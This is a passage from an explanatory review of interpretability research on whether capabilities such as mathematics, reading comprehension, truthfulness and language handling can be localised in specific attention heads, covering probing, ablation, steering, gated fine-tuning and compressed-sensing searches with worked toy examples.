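# Localising capabilities in attention heads: whether it can guide the improvement of language models, and what it explains

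## Attention heads, capabilities and five claims about localisation

Localising a capability in a language model means saying which parts of the network it corresponds to or depends on. The capabilities are broad, such as mathematical reasoning, reading comprehension or writing code. The parts are usually attention heads, small units that number in the hundreds or thousands in a modern model. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

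Part of the motive for localising capabilities is practical. Developers have mostly improved language models by using more data, more computing power and bigger networks. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, argues that this approach is running into bottlenecks and that further gains should come from finding the components responsible for a behaviour and then changing them. If arithmetic were located in a dozen known heads, a developer could pick training examples that exercise those heads, or adjust the heads directly, and afterwards explain the improvement. Whether that works depends a good deal on what "located in" means, and researchers have meant several things by it.

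### What an attention head computes

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model carries a long vector of numbers, which begins as a code for the token and gains information in every layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this vector the residual stream and treated it as a communication channel. The model's components read from the stream and add to it, but the stream itself does no processing.

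A layer has several attention heads, which work side by side, and a feed-forward block, which follows them. If $r^{(l)}$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, the layer's whole effect is a sum:

$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \sum_{h} W_h\, o_h + \mathrm{FF}^{(l)}$$

Here $o_h$ is the short vector that head $h$ computes, often 64 or 128 numbers long. $W_h$ is a matrix of learned weights that converts it to the length of the stream, which in large models can run to tens of thousands. The last term is the output of the feed-forward block, which reads the stream after the heads have added to it. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that comes before each read.)

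The head arrives at $o_h$ in two steps. It compares the current token with itself and with every earlier token, and turns the comparisons into weights $a_j$ that sum to one. It then takes from each of those tokens a value vector $v_j$, a linear transformation of the stream at that position, and adds the vectors up according to their weights:

$$o_h = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Suppose the text is "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". A head at the final word might put most of its attention weight on "Mary" and copy a vector from that position that makes "Mary" more likely as the next word. The basic function of a head is to move information between positions, which the feed-forward block cannot do because it processes each position separately.

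Because the heads' outputs add up, an experimenter can remove one head's output from the sum without changing the other heads in that layer. The layers above take this sum as input, so the removal changes their input and may change their outputs.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of six open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, in 32 layers of 32, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-14B has 1,920. Heads in these models share some weights within small groups, so neighbouring heads are not fully separate.

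### Capabilities and the tools for studying them

A capability is a kind of task that a model can do, and researchers usually measure it by the model's score on one or more datasets. Bair and colleagues measure mathematical reasoning with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. *Probing and Boosting Large Language Models Capabilities via Attention Heads* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines five capabilities and assigns data to each. Some datasets match their capability only loosely. For commonsense reasoning, the paper uses TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, so a head that correlates with success on it may have little to do with common sense.

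A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's internal activations. Zhao and colleagues give a model reading-comprehension questions, some with the right answer and some with a wrong one, record the output of a single head, and train a logistic regression on that output to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the probe succeeds on questions it has not seen, the head's output contains information about whether the answer is right, but the model may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

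Ablation means switching a component off and measuring what changes. Bair and colleagues set $o_h$ to zero for one or more heads and score the model again. If accuracy on GSM8K fell from 80% to 60%, the loss would be 20 points. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary value, since later layers may depend on a head's usual output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, therefore replaced a head's output with its average over many similar sentences, which keeps only the part that is constant across inputs.

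Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by adding a vector to its activations. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that pushes a chat model towards or away from refusing a request. Inference-time intervention applies the same idea to selected heads. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, for example by training it further on five thousand worked algebra problems. An enhancement is any steering, fine-tuning or better choice of training data that raises the model's score on a capability.

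### From pruning to named roles

In 2019 two groups reported that translation models could do without many of their heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off the heads of an English-to-French model one at a time. Of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, only 8 made a statistically significant difference, and removing 4 of those 8 improved the translations. When they removed heads together, they could take out about 20% of the heads in the translation model, and about 40% in BERT, an early language model from Google, before performance dropped sharply. Some layers needed more than one head. With a single head left in the last layer that connects the source sentence to the translation, the model lost at least 13.5 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from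 a starting score of 36. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The two results are not really comparable, because Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder as they pruned it. They froze the rest of the model so that it could not take over the work of the lost heads, but the remaining encoder heads still could.

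The heads that lasted longest under this pruning had recognisable roles. Some pointed to an adjacent word at least 90% of the time, some followed a grammatical relation such as that between a verb and its subject, and one in the first layer picked out the rarest words in the sentence. Researchers went on to look for such roles in language models. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, and Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their explanation involves 26 heads in seven classes, including "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the end of the sentence, and others that stop them from copying the wrong one. A survey, *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), lists truthfulness heads, iteration heads, inhibition heads and successor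 heads, which step from one number to the next. Zhao and colleagues and Bair and colleagues went from roles to capabilities. This is a bigger step than it looks, because a role is an operation, such as copying a name, that one can check by looking at what the head attends to and what it writes. A head can affect a capability, which is a score on a dataset, without performing any operation that could properly be called "reading comprehension".

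### Five meanings of "localised"

An author who calls a capability localised in certain heads may mean any of the following:

1. The capability's information is decodable at the head. A probe on its output can tell, say, right answers from wrong ones.
2. The head is necessary. When an experimenter ablates it, the capability fails or loses much of its score.
3. A set of heads is sufficient. Those heads still carry the capability with the other heads switched off.
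4. The head is a good place to change the model. Tuning, steering or ablating it raises the score more than the same treatment elsewhere.
5. The head explains how the capability arose.

Barez and colleagues measure the necessity of a set of heads as one minus the ratio of the model's score without them to its normal score, and their sufficiency as the ratio of the score with only those heads active to the normal score. Both measures need a random-head control, which repeats the measurement on a random set of the same size, because removing any set of heads may lower the score somewhat.

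Zhao and colleagues slide from one meaning to another. They begin with the "internal origins" of capabilities, use probes to find the heads "most predictive" of each one, and read a probe accuracy above 70% as a clear correspondence between heads and capabilities. On their own, the probes show only that the information is decodable. Bair and colleagues are more careful, calling their heads necessary but not sufficient because the model did quite poorly when they kept those heads and switched off most of the rest. Sufficiency is a harsh test for a broad capability, though. Ablating one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowers scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on general benchmarks, so a set of heads that leaves it out will probably fail whatever else it contains.

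### Two heads that carry the same information

None of the first four claims implies any of the others, as a toy model can show. The model's only task is to answer whether a number is even, which it always does correctly. Half of its inputs are even. An early layer computes the answer and stores it at the number's position, as 1 for even and 0 for odd. Two later heads, A and B, each copy that digit to the last position in the text, where a feed-forward block outputs "yes" if it receives a 1 from either head.

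A probe on A's output predicts the answer perfectly, and so does a probe on B's. If we ablate A, B still supplies the digit and the score stays at 100%, so A's necessity is 1 − 100/100 = 0. Ablating B alone gives the same result. If we ablate both, the model answers "no" to everything, which is right half the time and no better than guessing. Each head is decodable and is enough for the task without the other, so neither is necessary alone.

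Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects the difficulty to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. Testing causes in pairs would solve this simple case, but a model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 178 million triples.

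*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes less compute. It calls an arrangement like A and B an OR gate, and shows that ablation cannot fully recover such gates but the reverse experiment, pasting in a head's output from another input, can. If the toy model is run on an odd number and A's output from an even number is pasted in, the answer flips to "yes". This test misses AND gates, in which the feed-forward block needs a 1 from both heads. Pasting in one head's output would then do nothing, while ablating either head would break the model. In the language models that Chen and colleagues examined, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths for different functions, all of which the task needed.

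Real models come fairly close to the toy example. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the margin by which the model preferred the right name fell by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do little of the copying took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers. The repair is usually partial, though. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it for many heads in the later layers, across model sizes and families, but ablating one still leaves a small, noticeable loss. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet found components in a large language model as perfectly redundant as the two rocks. More often the components' effects add up, and removing any one of them does some damage. So a single-head ablation will often understate a head's contribution and, in the extreme case, hide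 it completely.

Adding a few more heads to the toy model shows that the remaining links between the claims do not hold. Suppose the feed-forward block is biased towards "no" and misses some large even numbers, which gives the model room to improve. Adding a vector along one particular direction of the residual stream would cancel the bias, and only head G can write in that direction.

| Toy head | What it does | Decodable? | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Would steering it raise the score? |
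|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Copies the answer, as B also does | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Copies the answer to a direction that no later component reads | Yes | No | No | No |
| D | Adds the same vector on every input, and the feed-forward block needs it | No | Yes | No | No |
| E and F | In a version about the sum of two numbers, E copies whether the first is even and F whether the second is | No, taken singly | Yes, each | Yes, together | No |
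| G | Adds nothing, but can write in the direction that cancels the bias | No | No | No | Yes |

The column on sufficiency assumes that background machinery such as D is in place. D's output never varies, so a probe can't get any information from it, but the model breaks without it. The averaging method of Wang and colleagues preserves constant output, so it would make D look dispensable. Whether a head counts as "necessary" therefore depends on how the experimenter switches it off. Bair and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B that directs nearly all its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Zeroing this head lowers scores on coding tests by 47 points, but it would be odd to call it a coding head.

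E and F work because a sum is even exactly when both numbers are odd or both are even. Knowing whether just one number is odd or even leaves a 50% chance of guessing the answer. Two of the heads that Bair and colleagues found to matter for arithmetic divide the work in a faintly similar way, with one tending to attend to the first number in an expression and the other to the second. A probe for the final answer could easily miss heads like these.

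The evidence on G from real models concerns facts more than capabilities. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the components with the largest causal role in a model's recall of a fact were not the most effective places to edit that fact. Barez and colleagues cite this result when they warn that even a causally validated mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

The claim about origins needs evidence from training, because all these tests are run on a finished model, and two training runs could arrive at the same heads by different routes. Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning after each pass through the data on a small German-to-English model. After the first two passes, the score fell in proportion to the number of heads they removed, as if all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the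 score. This roughly dates the split between important and unimportant heads but doesn't show what caused it.

### What interpretable enhancement would require

Zhao and colleagues say their method has potential for "interpretable enhancement of LLM abilities". They use the heads that their probes pick out to select training data, and the model scores higher after tuning. The higher score is an enhancement, but to make it interpretable one must also explain why the change worked in terms of the heads: which heads behave differently after tuning, what they now add to the residual stream, and how later layers turn that into better answers. Experiments can test such an explanation. If the gain depends on changes in certain heads, it should shrink when those heads are held to their old outputs, and the same procedure with randomly chosen heads should do worse.

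Ablation can identify heads whose removal improves a model's score without explaining what those heads had been doing wrong. The four heads whose removal improved translation in Michel and colleagues' experiments are an early example. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) examines whether, for any given task, ablating some small set of heads raises the score without further training.

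Data selection can mislead developers in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose that head C in the toy model, whose output nothing else in the model uses, is active only on questions about even numbers. A developer could select the training examples that activate C, tune the model on them and see its score rise. The probe on C would be accurate and the gain would be real, but C would not have contributed to the model's answers before or after tuning.

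## The case that capabilities correspond to particular heads

Researchers who tie capabilities to particular heads cite accurate probes as evidence. They also report that the model does better when they change those heads or use them to choose training data. Their method comes from earlier work on a single property, truthfulness.

### Truthfulness and inference-time intervention

Language models sometimes answer a question wrongly in one context and correctly in another. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, took this as a hint that a model's activations contain information about what is true that does not reach its output. They looked for that information in LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. TruthfulQA supplies several true and several false answers to each of its 817 questions, which makes 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer. The researchers trained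 one probe per head on its output $o_h$ at the last token of each pair:

$$p_h = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta_h \cdot o_h)$$

Here $p_h$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is true, and $\theta_h$ is a list of learned weights, one for each number in $o_h$. The probe was trained on four-fifths of the pairs and tested on the rest.

Probes trained on the outputs of many individual heads did no better than guessing. The probe on the best head, head 18 in layer 14, separated true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy. A probe trained on the outputs of all the heads reached 84.4%, so a simple classifier could extract nearly as much from one head as from the whole set. The model's own answers were about 40 points less accurate than the probes, although judging a supplied answer is easier than producing one.

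Li and colleagues then tried to close this gap by steering. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy, kept the top $K$, and shifted the output of each one whenever the model generated a token:

$$o_h \leftarrow o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,d_h$$

The direction $d_h$ runs from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. The factor $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. A search over settings gave 48 heads, about 5% of the total, and a strength of 15. Because the shift is the same for every input, a developer can build it into the model permanently with almost no extra computation.

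A model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. This score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions, and from 30.5% to 42.3% on LLaMA-7B itself. Random directions gave only 31.2% and shifting every head gave 35.4%, each at its best strength. The lower score from shifting every head favours localisation, since there would be no reason to leave heads out if location made no difference. The shifts learned from TruthfulQA also raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 35.7% to 40.2%.

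Stronger shifts made the model decline to comment more often. Li and colleagues do not claim to understand how the shift works inside the model, and leave this to future research.

### Five capabilities and their heads

Zhao and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to their five capabilities, and reused the 5,918 pairs from TruthfulQA for one of them.

| Capability | What it covers | Dataset | Examples |
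|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | Calculations and logical problems | MathQA | 5,970 |
| Reading comprehension | Finding and understanding information in long passages | RACE | 6,996 |
| Commonsense reasoning | Factual knowledge and common sense | TruthfulQA | 5,918 |
| Scientific reasoning | Applying scientific knowledge to problems | ScienceQA | 4,448 |
| Professional expertise | Cases in medicine and law | MedQA and LegalQA | 5,546 |

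One TruthfulQA question, for instance, asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The right answer is that nothing happens, and the wrong one is that watermelons grow in your stomach. For most datasets, Zhao and colleagues drew the wrong answers at random from the incorrect options. MathQA calls for a worked solution, so they had GPT-4 write plausible solutions with flawed reasoning. A probe might recognise these partly by their style.

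They trained one probe for every head and every capability, 5,120 in all for Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each on the held-out fifth of the data. In all three models with 7 billion parameters or more (LLaMA2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B), the probe on the best head for each capability scored above 70%.

Luck in picking the best of 1,024 heads doesn't explain scores this high. The smallest of the five validation sets has about 890 examples. With that many, if no head carried any information and the two classes were equally common, the best probe would reach only about 55%. Whatever these heads are doing, their outputs do differ between right and wrong answers.

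Zhao and colleagues took the 16 best heads for each of the five capabilities and found "remarkably little overlap". In Llama-3.1-8B, more than half of the selected heads were selected for only one capability, and only three were selected for three. LLaMA2-7B shows a similar pattern. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the heads correspond to *particular* capabilities. If the probes had found one general signal, such as "this answer looks right", the same heads should have ranked highest for every capability.

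Whether the overlap counts as low depends on the comparison, though. Two sets of 16 heads drawn at random from 1,024 would share a quarter of a head on average, and about 97% of the heads in five random sets would belong to only one of them. The real sets overlap far less than they would if the heads all reflected a single general signal and, if the unique share is not much above half, much more than they would by chance. Some heads seem to be informative about right answers in several fields. When Zhao and colleagues widened the selection to 32 heads per capability, the proportion shared by three capabilities rose to 8%.

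Their other evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. In the Llama 3 series, the heads most predictive of reading comprehension cluster in the middle layers, and in the Qwen2.5 series they sit somewhat higher. Within each series, heat maps of the probes' accuracy look alike across sizes. If the best heads were accidents of one training run, there would be no reason for their positions to recur at other sizes. Models in a series share a design and probably much of their training data, and either could produce this similarity.

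### From heads to training data

To improve a model using a map of its heads, Zhao and colleagues rely on a view of instruction tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on sample requests with good responses. By 2023, several groups had argued that this stage mostly activates abilities the model already has and teaches it little that is new. On this view, a training example's value depends largely on which ability it activates.

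They add a 2022 proposal that reading a few worked examples in a prompt affects a model in much the same way as a small step of gradient descent, the procedure by which training adjusts the weights. If so, a training example that puts the model in the same internal state as the worked examples should have a similar effect to training on the target task itself.

The heads determine where to compare those internal states. College physics, for instance, draws on mathematical and scientific reasoning (Zhao and colleagues made these assignments by hand), so the relevant heads are the 16 for each. Joining the outputs of those heads end to end gives one long vector $v$. The similarity between a candidate example and the task's worked examples is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

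$$s = \frac{v_{\text{candidate}} \cdot v_{\text{task}}}{\lVert v_{\text{candidate}} \rVert \, \lVert v_{\text{task}} \rVert}$$

The highest-scoring 5% of a large general pool becomes the training set. The procedure needs no gradients, so it takes less compute than a leading alternative, LESS, which selects examples by comparing the weight changes they would cause. Models tuned on the selected data also scored slightly higher than models tuned on data selected with LESS. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a test of whether they identified the right heads, because data chosen with the wrong ones should not have helped.

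This argument has a gap. The probes identify heads whose output separates right from wrong answers within one capability, whereas data selection requires heads whose output separates examples that exercise physics, say, from examples that exercise something else. A head could do the first but not the second, because it might respond to a wrong answer in the same way whatever the subject. The low overlap between the five sets makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

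### Probing for the kind of step

A probe can also learn to predict which kind of thinking a question calls for, which is closer to what data selection needs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a probe in *Cognitive Mirrors*. They had GPT-4o break reasoning problems into small steps and human annotators check the result, which left 570 problems and 3,402 steps. Each step has one of eight labels, including retrieval (finding information in the text), knowledge recall, mathematical calculation and inference. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the label from the heads' outputs and scored each head by its contribution to the prediction.

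The sets Ma and colleagues found contain more than 16 heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, 59 heads (6% of the total) serve calculation and 139 (14%) serve inference. They then suppressed each set in six models of up to 9 billion parameters and counted how many answers stayed close to the original ones. When they suppressed the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, 8% of its retrieval answers stayed close, compared with 85% when they suppressed an equal number of random heads. The effect on calculation was much weaker (66%, compared with 83% for random heads), and in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, suppressing random heads damaged calculation more than suppressing the chosen ones.

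Retrieval and recall were not cleanly separated either. Suppressing the recall heads of Llama-3.1-8B left 75% of its retrieval answers intact, which is consistent with separate functions. But suppressing the *retrieval* heads left only 33% of its recall answers intact, fewer than the 38% left after suppressing the recall heads. A second measure of similarity gives the opposite ranking, so it is unclear which set of heads recall depends on more.

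Ma and colleagues also steered the heads in four of the models, using the difference between the heads' average outputs on correctly and incorrectly answered steps. The models then answered between two and nine more of 49 retrieval questions correctly. On 100 problems from GSM8K, steering the calculation heads produced at most two more correct answers, and in one model it produced no gain. These results favour the view that capabilities correspond to heads, but the mathematical gains are too small to be strong evidence for it.

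### Heads that write particular words

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, identified heads without training a probe. A language model's last step compares the residual stream with a matrix that has one row for every token, and the tokens whose rows match best become the most likely to come next. Each row is therefore a direction with a known meaning. To find the heads for a concept such as countries, they keep only the rows for country names and measure how well combinations of those rows can reproduce what a head adds to the stream.

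The procedure is an old one from signal processing, called matching pursuit. Let $R$ hold the part of the head's output, over many inputs, that the chosen rows do not yet explain. At the start that is the whole output. Each round picks the row $D_j$ that matches the remainder best across all the inputs:

$$j^{*} = \arg\max_j \lVert D_j R^{\top} \rVert_1$$

The procedure then refits the combination of all the rows chosen so far, subtracts it from the head's output, and repeats, typically for 50 rounds. The head's score is the share of its output's variance that the final combination explains. The same procedure can describe a head's output if it uses the full vocabulary instead of one concept's words. For one head in layer 25 of Mistral-7B, an open model, the top words are December, July, April, October and February.

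Basile and colleagues tested the ranking by reversing the sign of the top heads' outputs. As controls, they used ten random sets of heads that matched the selected heads in number per layer but included none of them. On general-knowledge questions, reversing 8 of Mistral-7B's heads, or 0.8%, noticeably lowered performance where the answer was a country. Performance on the other questions fell more gradually, and reversing the random sets had no significant effect. They also selected 32 heads using a list of offensive words. Reversing these heads cut the number of toxic replies by a third on one set of provocative prompts and by half on another, while reversing random heads raised the number by 13% on the first set and lowered it by 5% on the second.

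*Head Pursuit* also amplified heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes images. Multiplying the outputs of 32 colour heads by five produced 2.4 times as many colour words, while doing the same to random heads made almost no difference. The captions' score on a standard quality measure fell by 11%, so "enhancing" colour here means mentioning it more often, not describing pictures better. A head that writes the names of months or colours is closer to the named roles of earlier research than to a capability. *Head Pursuit* adds to the case by showing, with careful controls, that a few heads can have specialised effects and that these heads can be identified from their outputs.

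### Heads for particular languages

Handling Chinese or Greek is a capability in the full sense, and here the case includes a measured gain in accuracy. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, placed a gate $m_h$ on every head, so that the head adds $W_h m_h o_h$ to the stream. With $L$ as the model's error in predicting text in a given language, a head's importance for that language is

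$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left| m_h \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h} \right| \cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left( \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h} < 0 \right) \right]$$

The first factor estimates how much the error would change if the gate closed. The second equals 1 when opening the gate wider would reduce the error and 0 otherwise, so heads that increase the error score 0. One forward and backward pass over a body of text scores every head, whereas ablation would need a separate run for each.

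Some heads scored highly in every language. Closing these "language-general" heads, about 1% of the total in the multilingual model Aya-23-8B, lowered the average quality score of its summaries from 78.5 to 66.2, while closing random heads lowered it by less than a point. Liu and colleagues excluded the language-general heads and called the remaining top 2% for each language its language-specific heads. Closing the Chinese-specific heads raised Aya's perplexity on Chinese, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.7 to 14.1, while closing random heads raised it to 8.9. In almost every case, closing a language's specific heads harmed performance in that language more than in any other.

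Disabling particular heads also gave some control over behaviour. Mistral-7B often summarised non-English articles in English, and only 35% of its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in Vietnamese. After Liu and colleagues disabled the 5% of heads most important for English, all its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in Vietnamese.

For the enhancement itself, they trained only the gates on the top 2% of heads and left the model's own weights alone. That meant 14 to 20 numbers per model, 200 training examples and about 30 seconds. The test was XQuAD, which asks questions about short passages in several languages. The figures are average accuracy in per cent over the five languages that they tested on each model:

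| Model | Unchanged | Gates on random heads | Gates on language heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 55.3 | 56.2 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.0 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 25.2 | 29.0 |

The gain averages about 5 points, but only about 1 point when the gates are placed on random heads. A 5-point gain from 20 numbers is remarkable, and the control makes it unlikely that training alone explains it. However, Liu and colleagues added the language-general heads back for this experiment, so some of the improvement may come from heads that serve every language.

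### Tuning only the chosen heads

Zhao and colleagues use the heads they identify to choose the fine-tuning data, but they don't confine the tuning to those heads. As a next step, they suggest fine-tuning only the heads for the capability that the developer wants to improve. Ma and colleagues also leave targeted fine-tuning to future work.

Two groups had already tried something similar in 2024. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B use for sums such as 42 plus 34. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence that had a neutral word in place of "plus", rather than training probes, and measured how much the right answer's score changed. Fewer than 5% of the heads had much effect, and these mostly attended to the numbers and the operation. Fine-tuning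 as few as 32 of the smaller model's 1,024 heads improved its mathematics at least as much as fine-tuning the whole model, and harmed its other abilities less.

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, came closer to the experiment that Zhao and colleagues propose, because they included heads chosen by probes. They trained vectors that the model adds to the outputs of 3% of its heads, and changed nothing else. Their own selection method first trained a scaling factor on every head, then kept the heads where it grew largest. Averaged over three models and three question-answering and reasoning tasks, accuracy was 73.4% with this method, 71.9% with heads chosen using the probes of Li and colleagues, and 69.4% with random heads. Without tuning, it was about 38%. Tuning random heads therefore produced most of the improvement, and choosing heads with probes added 2.5 points.

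The other open question is whether these findings hold in larger models. Zhao and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters because they lacked computing resources, and none of the other experiments of this kind described here went beyond 13 billion. Yin and colleagues warn that the largest models may behave differently, but they also cite earlier work that localised behaviour in models of 70 billion parameters or more.

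## The case that some capabilities depend on a few heads

Bair and colleagues located capabilities by switching off attention heads, without training any probes. They looked for task-specific heads, whose removal badly harms one capability and barely affects unrelated ones. In a summary for general readers, they suggest that a model with over a thousand heads may rely on five of them for mathematics.

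Ablation evidence is stronger than a correlation. If removing a head lowers the score much more than removing random heads does, something later in the model must depend on that head's output. Removing a head like C in the toy model would not change the score, because no later part of the model uses its output, even though that output predicts the answer.

The drawback is that finding these heads takes a lot of computation. The simplest method removes each head in turn, leaves out the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeats the process with the rest. Finding five heads in Llama-3.1-8B this way takes about 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 tests, and each test runs the model on a whole set of problems.

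### Finding the heads with few tests

Bair and colleagues cut the number of tests with compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing. It reconstructs a long list of numbers from a few measurements, provided that nearly all the numbers are close to zero. Here the list is $x$, with one entry for each head: the change in the model's score when that head is off. Each test switches off a random set of heads and records the score. For $M$ tests on $N$ heads,

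$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ lists the $M$ scores, $\beta_0$ is the score of the intact model and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $\Phi$ is a table with a row for each test and a column for each head. It holds a 1 where the test switches the head off and a 0 everywhere else.

With 100 tests and 1,024 heads, infinitely many lists $x$ would fit the scores. Two assumptions narrow them down. *Sparsity* means that only a few heads have a large effect on the task. *Additivity* means that removing several heads does roughly as much damage as the sum of removing each one alone. Lasso regression, a standard statistical method, then looks for a list that fits the scores and has few large entries:

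$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

The first term grows as the predicted scores differ more from the recorded ones. The second adds up the absolute values of all the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative entries in $\hat{x}$ are the candidates.

A miniature example with invented scores shows the idea. A model has six heads and scores 80 when intact. Four tests each switch off three heads:

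| Test | Heads switched off | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 50 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 70 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 40 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 80 |

The score doesn't drop in test 4, which suggests that heads 3, 5 and 6 don't matter. The other scores then follow if removing head 2 lowers the score by 30 points and removing head 4 lowers it by 10. The results would fit equally well if removing heads 1, 4 and 6 lowered the score by 10 points each, removing head 2 lowered it by 20, and removing head 5 raised it by 10. But these effects add up to 60 points in absolute size, compared with 40 in the simpler explanation, so the Lasso penalty excludes them. The example also assumes that the heads' effects are additive. If heads 2 and 4 were backups for each other, test 3 would show a loss that removing either head alone wouldn't cause.

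Four tests for six heads is a small reduction, but the reduction grows with the number of heads in the model. In theory, the number of tests rises in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$, where $N$ is the total number of heads and $k$ is the number that matter. For 5 heads out of 1,024, this is about 27 before multiplying by a constant, and doubling the total number of heads adds only three or four.

For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues ran 100 tests on 100 problems from GSM8K. Each test switched off 2% of the heads, or about 20. Switching off many more would have damaged the model so badly that the effect of any single head was hidden. Results were steadier when they balanced the tests so that every head was off about equally often, which meant in about two tests each.

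Comparing 100 tests with 5,120 somewhat overstates the method's saving, because it assumes that good settings are already known. The best number of tests and share of heads vary with the model and the task, and Bair and colleagues recommend trying nine combinations. Run separately, those take 1,800 tests, more than the 1,024 needed to remove each head once and pick the five whose removal hurts performance most.

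### What five heads are worth

Bair and colleagues then switched off the five best candidates together and scored the model on full datasets. For code, they used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the losses are averages over three runs of the search.

| Model | GSM8K, intact | Loss without five maths heads | MBPP, intact | Loss without five code heads |
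|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 58.4 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 46.2 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 32.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 37.6 | 34.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 53.6 | 49.0 |

Removing the maths heads lowered the average score on four general benchmarks by 0.2 to 1.3 points. As a control, Bair and colleagues removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B. This lowered its score by about 6 points on GSM8K but did not lower it on Arithmetic, a set of plain sums. So mathematical performance depends heavily on which heads are removed.

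The heads found with one dataset also matter on another, at least in the larger Llama models. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the five heads found with GSM8K lowered the Arithmetic score by 60 points, and ablating five found with Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, ablating the GSM8K heads lowered the GSM8K score by 23 points but the Arithmetic score by only 2, and the two searches found no heads in common. The heads found in this smallest model may have more to do with reading or writing out a worked solution than with calculating.

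For code, the result depends on the model family. Removing five heads lowered the score by about a fifth in the Llama models and by nine-tenths or more in the Qwen models. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model could no longer solve a single exercise. The damage was also less confined to the target skill. Removing the code heads from Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its general average by 3.7 points, mostly because its score on one benchmark, HellaSwag, fell from 80 to 71.

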